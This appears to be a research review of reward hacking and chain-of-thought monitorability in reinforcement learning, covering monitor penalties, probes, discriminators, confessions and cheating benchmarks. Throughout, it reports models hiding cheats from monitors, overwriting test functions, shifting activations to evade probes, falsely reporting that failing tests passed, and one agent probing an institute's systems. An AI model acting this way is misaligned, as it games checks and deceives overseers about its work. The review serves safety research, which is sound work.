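In all of these cases, the reasoning has stopped telling a reader what the model will do. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tried to repair this connection with an extra reward. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with loopholes:

- Programming problems, where the reward depended on two visible tests and a third test stayed hidden.
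- Hard mathematics problems, with the loophole for negative answers that Wang and colleagues had used.
- Translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, where the translation only had to compile. A trivial statement with no connection to the original would earn the reward.

When trained on the task reward alone, the model stopped revealing its cheats in its reasoning in mathematics and Lean. Adding a penalty from a monitor made the reasoning even less revealing in all three tasks. In programming, the penalty reduced cheating for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, and then the cheating returned without showing in the reasoning.

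The extra reward uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. For a task *x*, a chain of thought *z* and an output *o*, Anwar and colleagues estimate it as

log P(*o* | *z*, *x*) − log [ (1/*K*) Σ<sub>k</sub> P(*o* | *z*<sub>k</sub>, *x*) ],

where the *z*<sub>k</sub> are the chains of thought from *K* = 16 attempts at the same task, including this one. The first term measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning. The second measures how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from all the attempts.

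Suppose there are only four attempts, and a program has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three chains of thought. The average is 0.275, so the estimate is log(0.8/0.275) ≈ 1.07. If the reasoning has no influence on the program, all four probabilities are equal and the estimate is log 1 = 0. The researchers also divide the estimate by the length of the output and cap the reward.

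Together, this reward and the monitor's penalty discourage cheating whether or not the reasoning reveals it. A cheat that follows honest-looking reasoning earns little extra reward because the reasoning doesn't predict it, while one that the reasoning reveals earns the extra reward but triggers the penalty. An honest attempt can earn the reward and avoid the penalty, and refuted guesses shouldn't count against it as long as the rest of the reasoning leads to the output.

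With the extra reward, the programming model gradually stopped cheating and the mathematics model never started. The Lean model cheated much less but didn't stop.

The reward doesn't target cheating directly. If *y* records whether the output cheats, the information that reasoning carries about the output splits into two parts:

*I*(*o*; *z* | *x*) = *I*(*y*; *z* | *x*) + *I*(*o*; *z* | *x*, *y*).

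A monitor needs information about cheating, but the reward gives equal credit for information about everything else in the output, such as how a program is organised. A model could therefore earn the reward with reasoning that predicts those details and leaves out the cheat.

Anwar and colleagues also had a language model grade the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how fully it explained the answer). Legibility was at least 3.9 in every version, including those that concealed cheating. In mathematics, the monitor's penalty raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3, while the monitor became less accurate. Clear and detailed reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't cheating.

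A model could game the extra reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training the larger GPT-OSS-120B on science questions, using two prompts that explained the grading. The share of chains of thought containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55% with the first prompt and 26% with the second, but a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1%. The mutual information rose from 0.051 to 0.064 with the first prompt and 0.058 with the second, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference.

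It is unclear how much the extra reward reduces accuracy. With the ordinary prompt, the model trained on the extra reward got 81.6% of the questions right, compared with 91.4% when trained on the task reward alone. With the prompts that explained the grading, it got 90% to 91%.

In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used the same kind of reward in a separate training stage, with no monitor involved. This improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, including one they had trained against a monitor. The damage can therefore be at least partly reversed.

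### Penalizing invented statements

Fabrication needs a different check, because an invented statement may look like any other sentence. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied small models that answer questions about a given passage, so a checker could compare each sentence of reasoning with the passage. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the passage supported 67% of the answers, but only 6% of the chains of thought had no unsupported sentences. GRPO training that rewarded only correct answers made the answers better supported but the reasoning worse. Some of the unsupported sentences were probably misreadings or guesses, not fabrications.

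Nie and colleagues gave each sentence its own reward. If the final answer was right, a supported sentence earned +1 and an unsupported one −1. If the answer was wrong, all the reasoning got −1.

The model then learned to write sentences that were true but added nothing, because each earned the full reward. To stop this, the researchers compared each sentence with the earlier sentence it most resembled. If the two were nearly the same, the reward fell by 0.2 the first time, 0.4 the second time and so on, until the sentence earned nothing. They added a second penalty for repeated phrases. They also cut the reasoning at the first unsupported sentence and had the model continue from there, so that training could compare two continuations of the same supported beginning.

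| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Answers supported by the passage | Overlap with the reference answer (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO on correct answers | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Without the penalty for empty sentences | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| Without the penalty for repeated phrases | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| Without the new continuations | 67.2% | 54.3 |

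The new continuations mattered most, and the penalty for empty sentences made only a small difference. In a separate check on news articles, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21% to 8% for right answers and from 41% to 14% for wrong ones.

This method could easily penalize honest search. If a model writes "perhaps the battle was in 1815" and then finds a different date in the passage, a strict checker may still mark the guess as unsupported. When the answer is wrong, the method also penalizes every sound sentence that led up to it.

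In the date parser example, such a checker would suit the agent's final report better than its search for the fault. The checker could compare the agent's claim about its test run with the command log, but the agent's guess about time zones can't have a source yet, because the agent hasn't found the fault.

### Did honest search suffer?

These experiments measured concealment more thoroughly than harm to honest work:

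| Study | Evidence about honest work | Evidence about concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Genuine solutions | Share of cheats the monitor caught |
| Anwar and colleagues | Share of outputs that passed the true check | Monitor accuracy |
| Zhou and Tao | Programs that passed the hidden tests | Monitor score compared with actual cheating |
| *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* | Task performance | Monitorability |
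| Nie and colleagues | Answer accuracy | None; they counted unsupported sentences |
| Yan and Hewitt | None | Share of cheats the monitor caught |

The evidence about honest work covers only successful results, not how often a model tested a guess and rejected it, or considered cheating and decided against it. Baker and colleagues found an increase in genuine solutions, which is encouraging because an agent that had stopped searching would probably have solved fewer tasks. But the penalty could still have removed honest remarks such as "perhaps the test is wrong" without changing the number of genuine solutions.

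A similar question applies to Nie and colleagues' results. One of their models generated about an eighth as many tokens as it did with GRPO. They present this as a gain in efficiency. Much of the missing text may have been repetition, but some may have been useful exploration.

### The policy of not grading reasoning

After the penalty experiment, OpenAI recommended that developers of advanced reasoning models avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Light pressure had improved the agent, but a developer without a reliable measure of cheating couldn't tell when to stop. Following this advice might mean releasing a slightly weaker model or one that costs more to run, which Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". If the raw reasoning is unfit for users, a separate model can summarise it for them. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak,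 Balesni and colleagues from several laboratories likewise asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

The policy also protects honest attempts, because a monitor that doesn't affect the reward can't mistakenly penalise a guess that turns out to be wrong. Developers can still use monitors to find and close loopholes. Even this puts slight pressure on the reasoning, since developers close the loopholes that appear in it, and training may continue to reinforce the use of others. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect.

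Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally broken the policy. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describes three cases at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). In the largest, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. In the third case, Anthropic exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

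Redwood thinks that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the largest error. At a rate of 8%, the chance that 100 samples contain at least one exposed chain of thought is 1 − 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99.9%. For the 0.01% error, the chance is about 1%. Developers can look for rare errors by changing only the reasoning in many rollouts and checking whether the reward changes.

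Redwood praised OpenAI in the same article for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then scanned its past training runs with a new detection system and found that some graders had also read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) examines OpenAI's account.

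### How much harm did the accidents do?

OpenAI concluded that the accidents were unlikely to have had substantial effects. Unlike the monitor in Baker and colleagues' experiment, a grader that can read the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise anything in it, and OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards. Its models' scores on a test from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which measures how well a monitor can predict behaviour from reasoning, also stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran further experiments, most of which put more samples under pressure than the accidents had, and the properties of reasoning it measured did not change substantially.

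Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Its remaining concern is that the tests could miss a narrow change. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader penalises it only in those rollouts. The model might learn to omit such remarks while the rest of its reasoning stays equally informative, so its monitorability score wouldn't change. Redwood thinks it is plausible but unlikely, perhaps 3%, that the accidents suppressed such evidence.

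In that scenario, only 15 rollouts in a million would carry the penalty (1.5% × 0.1%). Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. Whether so few penalties could matter depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret. Redwood suspects the total was so large that even a tiny fraction of it would exceed the training in most published experiments. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

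Redwood was more critical of Anthropic, saying that its errors significantly reduced confidence in the models' reasoning as evidence of intent. But Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the article, doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects that the models don't separate reasoning from output very strongly, so training on outputs also changes the reasoning. This resembles the first effect that *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes. If he is right, keeping graders away from the reasoning would solve only part of the problem.

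Factors other than grading may also make models' written reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes help models solve problems without written reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

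According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026), GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of tests with medium-length chains of thought. Two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, did so in 16.1% and 1.7% of tests. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it.

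## Which training methods reduce cheating without reducing honest search?

A penalty for cheating has to be large enough to discourage it, but small enough that an honest attempt is still worthwhile despite the risk of being wrongly flagged. The range between those limits can be narrow.

Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and a cheat earns the reward 90% of the time. A monitor flags 61% of cheats and 17% of honest attempts, which were the rates for Ren and colleagues' judges. The other numbers are invented. Success pays 1, a flag costs *L*, and an agent that declines the task gets 0. The average rewards are:

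- Honest attempt: 0.30 − 0.17*L*
- Cheat: 0.90 − 0.61*L*
- Declining: 0

Honesty has a higher expected reward than cheating only if the penalty *L* is above 0.60/0.44, or about 1.36. Trying has a higher expected reward than declining only if *L* is below 0.30/0.17, or about 1.76. Training therefore favours cheating when *L* is below the first threshold and giving up when it is above the second.

More false alarms narrow this window from both sides:

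| Honest attempts flagged | Penalty must be above | Penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.07 | 6.00 |
| 10% | 1.18 | 3.00 |
| 17% | 1.36 | 1.76 |
| 20% | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 1.67 | 1.20 (no penalty works) |

The window closes when the monitor flags just over 20% of honest attempts. In general, a suitable penalty exists only if

(false-alarm rate / catch rate) < (honest success rate / cheat success rate).

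In the example, the left side is 0.28 and the right side is 0.33. Hard tasks make the condition much stricter. If honest attempts succeeded only 10% of the time, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 7% of them.

Training methods differ in which of these numbers they change:

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Closing loopholes | Cheats succeed less often |
| Better monitors | The monitor catches more cheats or flags fewer honest attempts |
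| Easier problems | Honest attempts succeed more often |
| A second reward based on demonstrations | A successful cheat pays less than an honest success |
| Payment for candour | An honest failure pays more than nothing |

### Closing the loophole

If a cheat never earns the reward, the developer doesn't need to penalize it or have a monitor judge honest attempts. The difficulty is finding the loopholes. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated part of this work with BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing the tasks. On four benchmarks, the share of tasks with a working hack fell from nearly 100% to under 10%.

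A new test added to block a cheat may be wrong and reject correct programs, which lowers the honest success rate. Developers should therefore try each new test on a known correct solution first. Some loopholes will remain even after such repairs, so developers also need a way to discourage the cheats that still work.

### Penalties compared with a run that had no loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, compared several ways of doing this. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 992 programming problems. The model wrote programs without a chain of thought, so the monitors checked its output or internal activations and put no direct pressure on written reasoning.

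The model could exploit the loophole from the first version of SimHack by replacing the `run_tests()` function with its own. Before training, it cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of attempts. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards it cheated on 79% of test problems. It solved another 14% but still replaced the function.

The researchers tried three responses to cheating:

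- A *penalty* subtracted as much from a flagged attempt as a correct program earned.
- *Screening* left flagged attempts out of the training update.
- *Inoculation prompting* encouraged the model to exploit loopholes during training. The researchers then removed this instruction for the test, hoping that the model would not cheat without it.

The penalty and screening each need a monitor. One monitor was perfect because it used the hidden tests. The researchers also made less accurate versions of it by flipping some of its labels at random. The two realistic monitors were a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

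Each version was trained three times, and a run counted as hacked if cheats outnumbered correct programs at any step. The comparison model trained without the loophole and cheated about 0% of the time.

| Intervention | Cheating after training | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | Correct answers declined late in some runs |
| Perfect monitor, penalty | About 0% | Higher than without the loophole |
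| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% | Higher than without the loophole |
| 90% accurate monitor, penalty | 15% on average; one run hacked | Lower than with a perfect monitor |
| 70% accurate monitor, penalty | No run above 20% | Lower still |
| 90% or 70% accurate monitor, screening | More than with the penalty | Smaller loss than with the penalty |
| Probe, penalty | 0% | Clearly better than with the judge |
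| Probe, screening | One run hacked | Clearly better than with the judge |
| Judge, penalty | No run above 20% | Well below the perfect monitor and the probe |
| Judge, screening | Two runs hacked | Well below the perfect monitor and the probe |
| Inoculation prompting | From low to almost total, depending on the run | Lower, especially with the prompt that protected best |

The result with the perfect monitor is encouraging because the monitor removed the cheating and the model still learned to program. It also beat training without the loophole, which the researchers did not expect. They suggest that the model may try something similar to cheating even when there is no loophole, or that cheating goes along with poor problem-solving in general.

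With imperfect monitors of the same accuracy, screening left coding performance 2.3 percentage points higher than the penalty did, but cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run. GRPO spreads a penalty over the whole attempt, so a false alarm also discourages sound code, whereas with screening it only wastes the attempt. But screening doesn't discourage cheating, and it let related behaviour increase, such as replacing the test function in a correct solution.

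The one penalty run that failed had a penalty that was too small. A successful program earned 3, plus 0.5 for correct formatting, and a flag cost 3. The monitor missed 10% of cheats, so a cheat earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest program that failed the tests earned only 0.5, so training favoured cheating over honest failure. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have lowered the reward for a wrongly flagged honest failure from −2.5 to −3.5.

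### Monitors that stop working

Three runs per method are few, and the same researchers got worse results with ten in a follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). Most runs with a probe or judge still ended in cheating, and coding performance finished close to where it had started. Even screening with a perfect monitor failed in four of ten runs, because the model still practised replacing the test function in attempts that didn't count as cheats.

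The new probe probably did worse because it was trained on unrelated examples of deception, whereas the earlier probe was trained on examples of the loopholes themselves. A developer who didn't know the loophole in advance would have to use unrelated examples. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheats from three earlier runs and then repeated those runs, the model didn't hack in any of them. The probe also suppressed cheating in new runs, but in those runs the model's internal activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores.

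A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. A simulated monitor that was right only 70% of the time worked as well as or better than realistic monitors that started out at least as accurate. Its errors were random, so the model had no pattern to learn. A realistic monitor repeats the same kinds of mistake, which the model can learn to exploit, so the 61% catch rate in the illustration would not hold during training.

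With Qwen3 235B as the judge, more cheating programs came with reassuring additions. The share followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Switching judges would not have helped much, because in three of these runs the judge's accuracy fell by 43% and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. More capable judges remained more reliable during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge and 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was.

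Some runs also exceeded the upper limit of the penalty window. When the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion score and could reach twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs collapsed. The model stopped trying to solve the problems and wrote short, valid programs that did nothing useful, such as a function that returned its own input. In a typical collapse, almost all of the flagged attempts had been false alarms. Wrong answers received a higher reward if they avoided a flag, so training favoured programs that the monitor was unlikely to flag.

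False alarms can also weaken a monitor without any cheating. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never cheated, but the probe flagged about 60% of its early attempts. By the end it flagged almost none, because the model's activations had changed. On cheats from other runs, the probe's detection rate fell from 89% to 48%, which a developer looking only at the programs would have missed.

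### Easier problems

Making the problems easier reduced cheating without any change to the monitor. Wong and colleagues compared three training sets on which the model initially solved 20%, 38% and 49% of problems. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set. Doubling the length of training on that set made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not merely delay cheating.

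The average rewards may explain this. With a 90% accurate monitor and a model that solves 35% of problems, Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average (0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3), compared with 0.8 for cheating. If the model solves 20% of problems, the same calculation gives 0.8, so an honest attempt earns no more than cheating.

A developer can't avoid hard problems altogether, because they are where a model most needs to search. In this experiment, though, the model trained on easier problems scored about 4 percentage points higher on the standard test than the one trained on hard problems, probably because it spent less of its training on cheating. A sensible compromise is to start with problems the model can often solve and add harder ones as it improves.

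### What the improved monitors cost

Wong and colleagues combined easier problems and more sensitive monitors with a stronger judge or, for probes, with screening. They tested this combination on two other tasks. In the first, a medical chatbot earned half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. With the improved judge, the chatbot agreed with wrong diagnoses as rarely as a model trained without this loophole, and it was no less medically accurate than the unmonitored model.

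The second task, writing short biographies, tested fabrication more directly. The reward weighted the number of facts twice as heavily as the share that Wikipedia supported. Without a monitor, the model padded its paragraphs with invented dates and names, and the supported share fell from 23% to 11%. The improved judge stopped the padding and raised the supported share to 32%. A model trained with equal weights reached 49%, so correcting the reward worked better than monitoring the model. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance.

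It also matters whether a safeguard harms performance when there is no cheating to catch. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested Advantage Modification, which uses signs of a shortcut to adjust how strongly GRPO reinforces an attempt. Without it, two small models cheated on 99.9% and 78.9% of problems and honestly solved fewer than 2%. The method reduced cheating and restored much of their coding ability. In a version of the task without a loophole, none of the safeguards tested noticeably changed coding performance. This result is better evidence than a low cheating rate that the safeguards preserve honest work, although it still counts only solved problems.

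### Demonstrations as a second reward

Instead of describing cheating to a monitor, a developer can show the model what acceptable work looks like. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained two models together. One model writes solutions. The other, called the *discriminator*, learns to tell those solutions from demonstrations. The reward is

(1 if the solution passes, otherwise 0) × (the discriminator's estimate that it is a demonstration).

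A solution that passes in an unusual way therefore earns little reward. The discriminator is updated throughout training, so a cheat that it misses at first becomes easier to detect as the cheat becomes more common.

The experiments used Countdown-Code, a version of the Countdown number game in which the model returns both a solution file and a test file. The model can cheat by changing the tests to earn the reward. All of the methods started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained to imitate demonstrations written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 10% of which contained cheating.

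| Training after imitation | Cheating | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little | About 20% |
| Reward for passing the tests | Over 96% | Collapsed |
| Discriminator's score alone | Little | No meaningful gain |
| Product of the two | 1% | About 60% |

The combined method came close to a model trained on the true tests. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to detect it. Penalising drift from the starting model, the usual way to keep a model close to its demonstrations, left cheating above 96% at every penalty strength tried. The penalty compares individual tokens, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

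The success with imperfect demonstrations is surprising. An ideal discriminator would give each type of solution the score ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ is its share of the demonstrations and π is its share of the model's passing solutions. If 10% of the demonstrations and 90% of the model's passing solutions are cheats, a cheat scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest solution scores 0.9. Even if honest attempts pass only 30% of the time, they earn 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 on average, compared with 0.1 for a cheat that always passes.

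As cheating becomes rarer, however, a cheat's score rises. Cheating and honest attempts would earn the same once cheats fell to about 44% of passing solutions, or about 21% if honest attempts passed 60% of the time. The measured rate was only 1%. The discriminator may have detected other differences between the model's cheats and o4-mini's, so developers shouldn't assume that the method will always tolerate flawed demonstrations.

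This approach does little to penalize failed branches. The discriminator received only the two files, not the chain of thought, so a refuted guess could not lower the score. For the same reason, it would miss a false statement in the reasoning or a cheat that left both files looking normal. An honest failure still earns nothing, as with an ordinary outcome reward.

The discriminator may discourage honest search by penalizing a correct but original solution that looks unlike the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues found the pressure to resemble demonstrations useful in a bug-fixing task. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the model kept to small edits like those of human programmers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning led it to rewrite whole programs. But the same pressure would discourage the date-parser agent from attempting a rewrite even if that were the best repair. Developers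 can limit this effect by choosing which features the discriminator sees.

### The agent that is already stuck

The penalty window is calculated as if a model chose between honesty and cheating at the start, but models often cheat after an honest attempt has failed. A stuck agent has already lost its 30% chance of success. If it admits failure, it earns nothing and still risks a false alarm, so its average reward is −0.17*L*, where *L* is the penalty. If it cheats, its average reward is 0.90 − 0.61*L*. Admitting failure is better only if *L* is above 0.90/0.44, or about 2.05. But any penalty above 1.76 makes not trying better than trying honestly. With these numbers, no penalty makes it best for the agent both to try honestly and to admit failure when stuck.

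Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, studied models' internal activations before and after cheating. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no cheating, and measured the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story. In Qwen3.6-27B, this "task badness" signal rose over the turns before the model cheated and fell sharply afterwards. The pattern was weaker or absent in some tests of two other models.

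They then subtracted the signal while Qwen worked on a programming task with contradictory tests, which no honest program could pass:

- With no change, the agent cheated 97% of the time.
- With a moderate reduction, it cheated 39% of the time. It still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but kept submitting honest fixes for longer.
- With twice that reduction, it never cheated. In 13 of 20 runs, however, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed when they had just failed.

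This technique adjusts a finished model and is not a training method, but it provides rare direct evidence about honest persistence. It also shows that measuring only cheating can mislead. The strongest setting had the lowest cheating rate because the agent could no longer recognise its own failures, and its reports became false.

### Paying for candour

Another remedy is to reward honest failure. Suppose the developer gives a reward of 0.2 when an agent tries, fails and says so. A stuck agent then does better by admitting failure if *L* is above 0.70/0.44, or about 1.59. The average reward for an honest attempt is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2 − 0.17*L*, so trying beats declining if *L* is below about 2.59. No value of *L* met both conditions without the reward for honest failure, but any value between about 1.59 and 2.59 now does.

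The reward for abstaining has to depend on a real attempt. If an agent can also get 0.2 for declining at once, trying is worthwhile only when *L* is below about 1.41, so there is again no workable value of *L*. A model could exploit this reward by giving up on problems it could have solved, as the small models did when they learned to answer "Unknown" to every puzzle. It could also run a few superficial experiments before giving up. For the date parser, the developer could check the command log for guesses that the agent really tested, and mix in tasks that the model is known to be capable of solving.

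A developer can also reward an agent for reporting that a task is broken or open to cheating. An agent that notices it can edit the test file could then get more reward for reporting the flaw than for exploiting it. This helps honest agents most when the task is impossible, because they get credit for explaining why they can't succeed. The developer also learns which tasks to repair.

Rewarding an agent for reporting loopholes would encourage false reports, so each report needs proof. For example, the agent might submit two almost identical wrong programs, of which only the one with the cheat passes. The developer could include some secure tasks to catch false reports, and some with planted loopholes to catch agents that use them without reporting them. Even when reports are accurate, the reward encourages the agent to spend its time looking for loopholes and may make it better at finding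 them. The scheme is only a proposal, so its effect on honest search is unknown.

In the method described in OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), the model gives its main answer and is then asked to report, in a separate *confession*, where it did or didn't follow its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. The date-parser agent could therefore admit that it ran only three tests without losing the reward for repairing the parser.

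OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to confess, rewarding the confession separately from the main answer. When the model had misbehaved or left out a shortcoming in its main answer, it often confessed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. Separate rewards remove one reason to conceal a failure, but confession alone doesn't discourage cheating, because the model keeps the full reward for its answer. If the developer used confessions to lower that reward, the model would again have a reason to hide its cheating.

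A model could exploit the confession reward by convincing the grader of a false account. It could also confess to so many vague faults that one of them is bound to be true, much as Claude Mythos Preview added many caveats to earn an honesty reward. A grader would need to compare each admission with the record and mark down any that don't match.

Models may also fail to classify what they did as cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of cybersecurity runs. When the testers asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half the cases. They often acknowledged the action but presented it as permitted. A useful confession therefore has to describe what the model did, so the developer can judge whether it was allowed.

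In the most serious incident in those tests, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. An accepted way to report a broken task would at least have let it finish legitimately.

### Where deployed models stand

Cheating rates differ widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured reward hacking by agents in late 2026. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

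Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If these opportunities were independent, an agent that cheats on 0.8% of them would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test, so rates from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, and Grok reached 78%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports rates from 0% to 13.9% for 13 somewhat older models.

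The low rates are also hard to credit to any particular training method. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had changed everything from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, so the improvement could have several causes.

Honest reporting needs to be measured separately from cheating. Suppose an agent can't finish a task because a file is missing. This is an honest failure, but if the agent's report doesn't mention it, the user may think the task is finished. A benchmark that counts only cheating could miss this omission.

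Low cheating rates alone don't show that training preserved honest search. An agent that declined every task would have a cheating rate of 0%, and so would the collapsed models that returned their own input. To detect a loss of honest search, a benchmark would also have to count how many solvable tasks the agent completes honestly and how many different approaches it tests on hard tasks before reporting failure.
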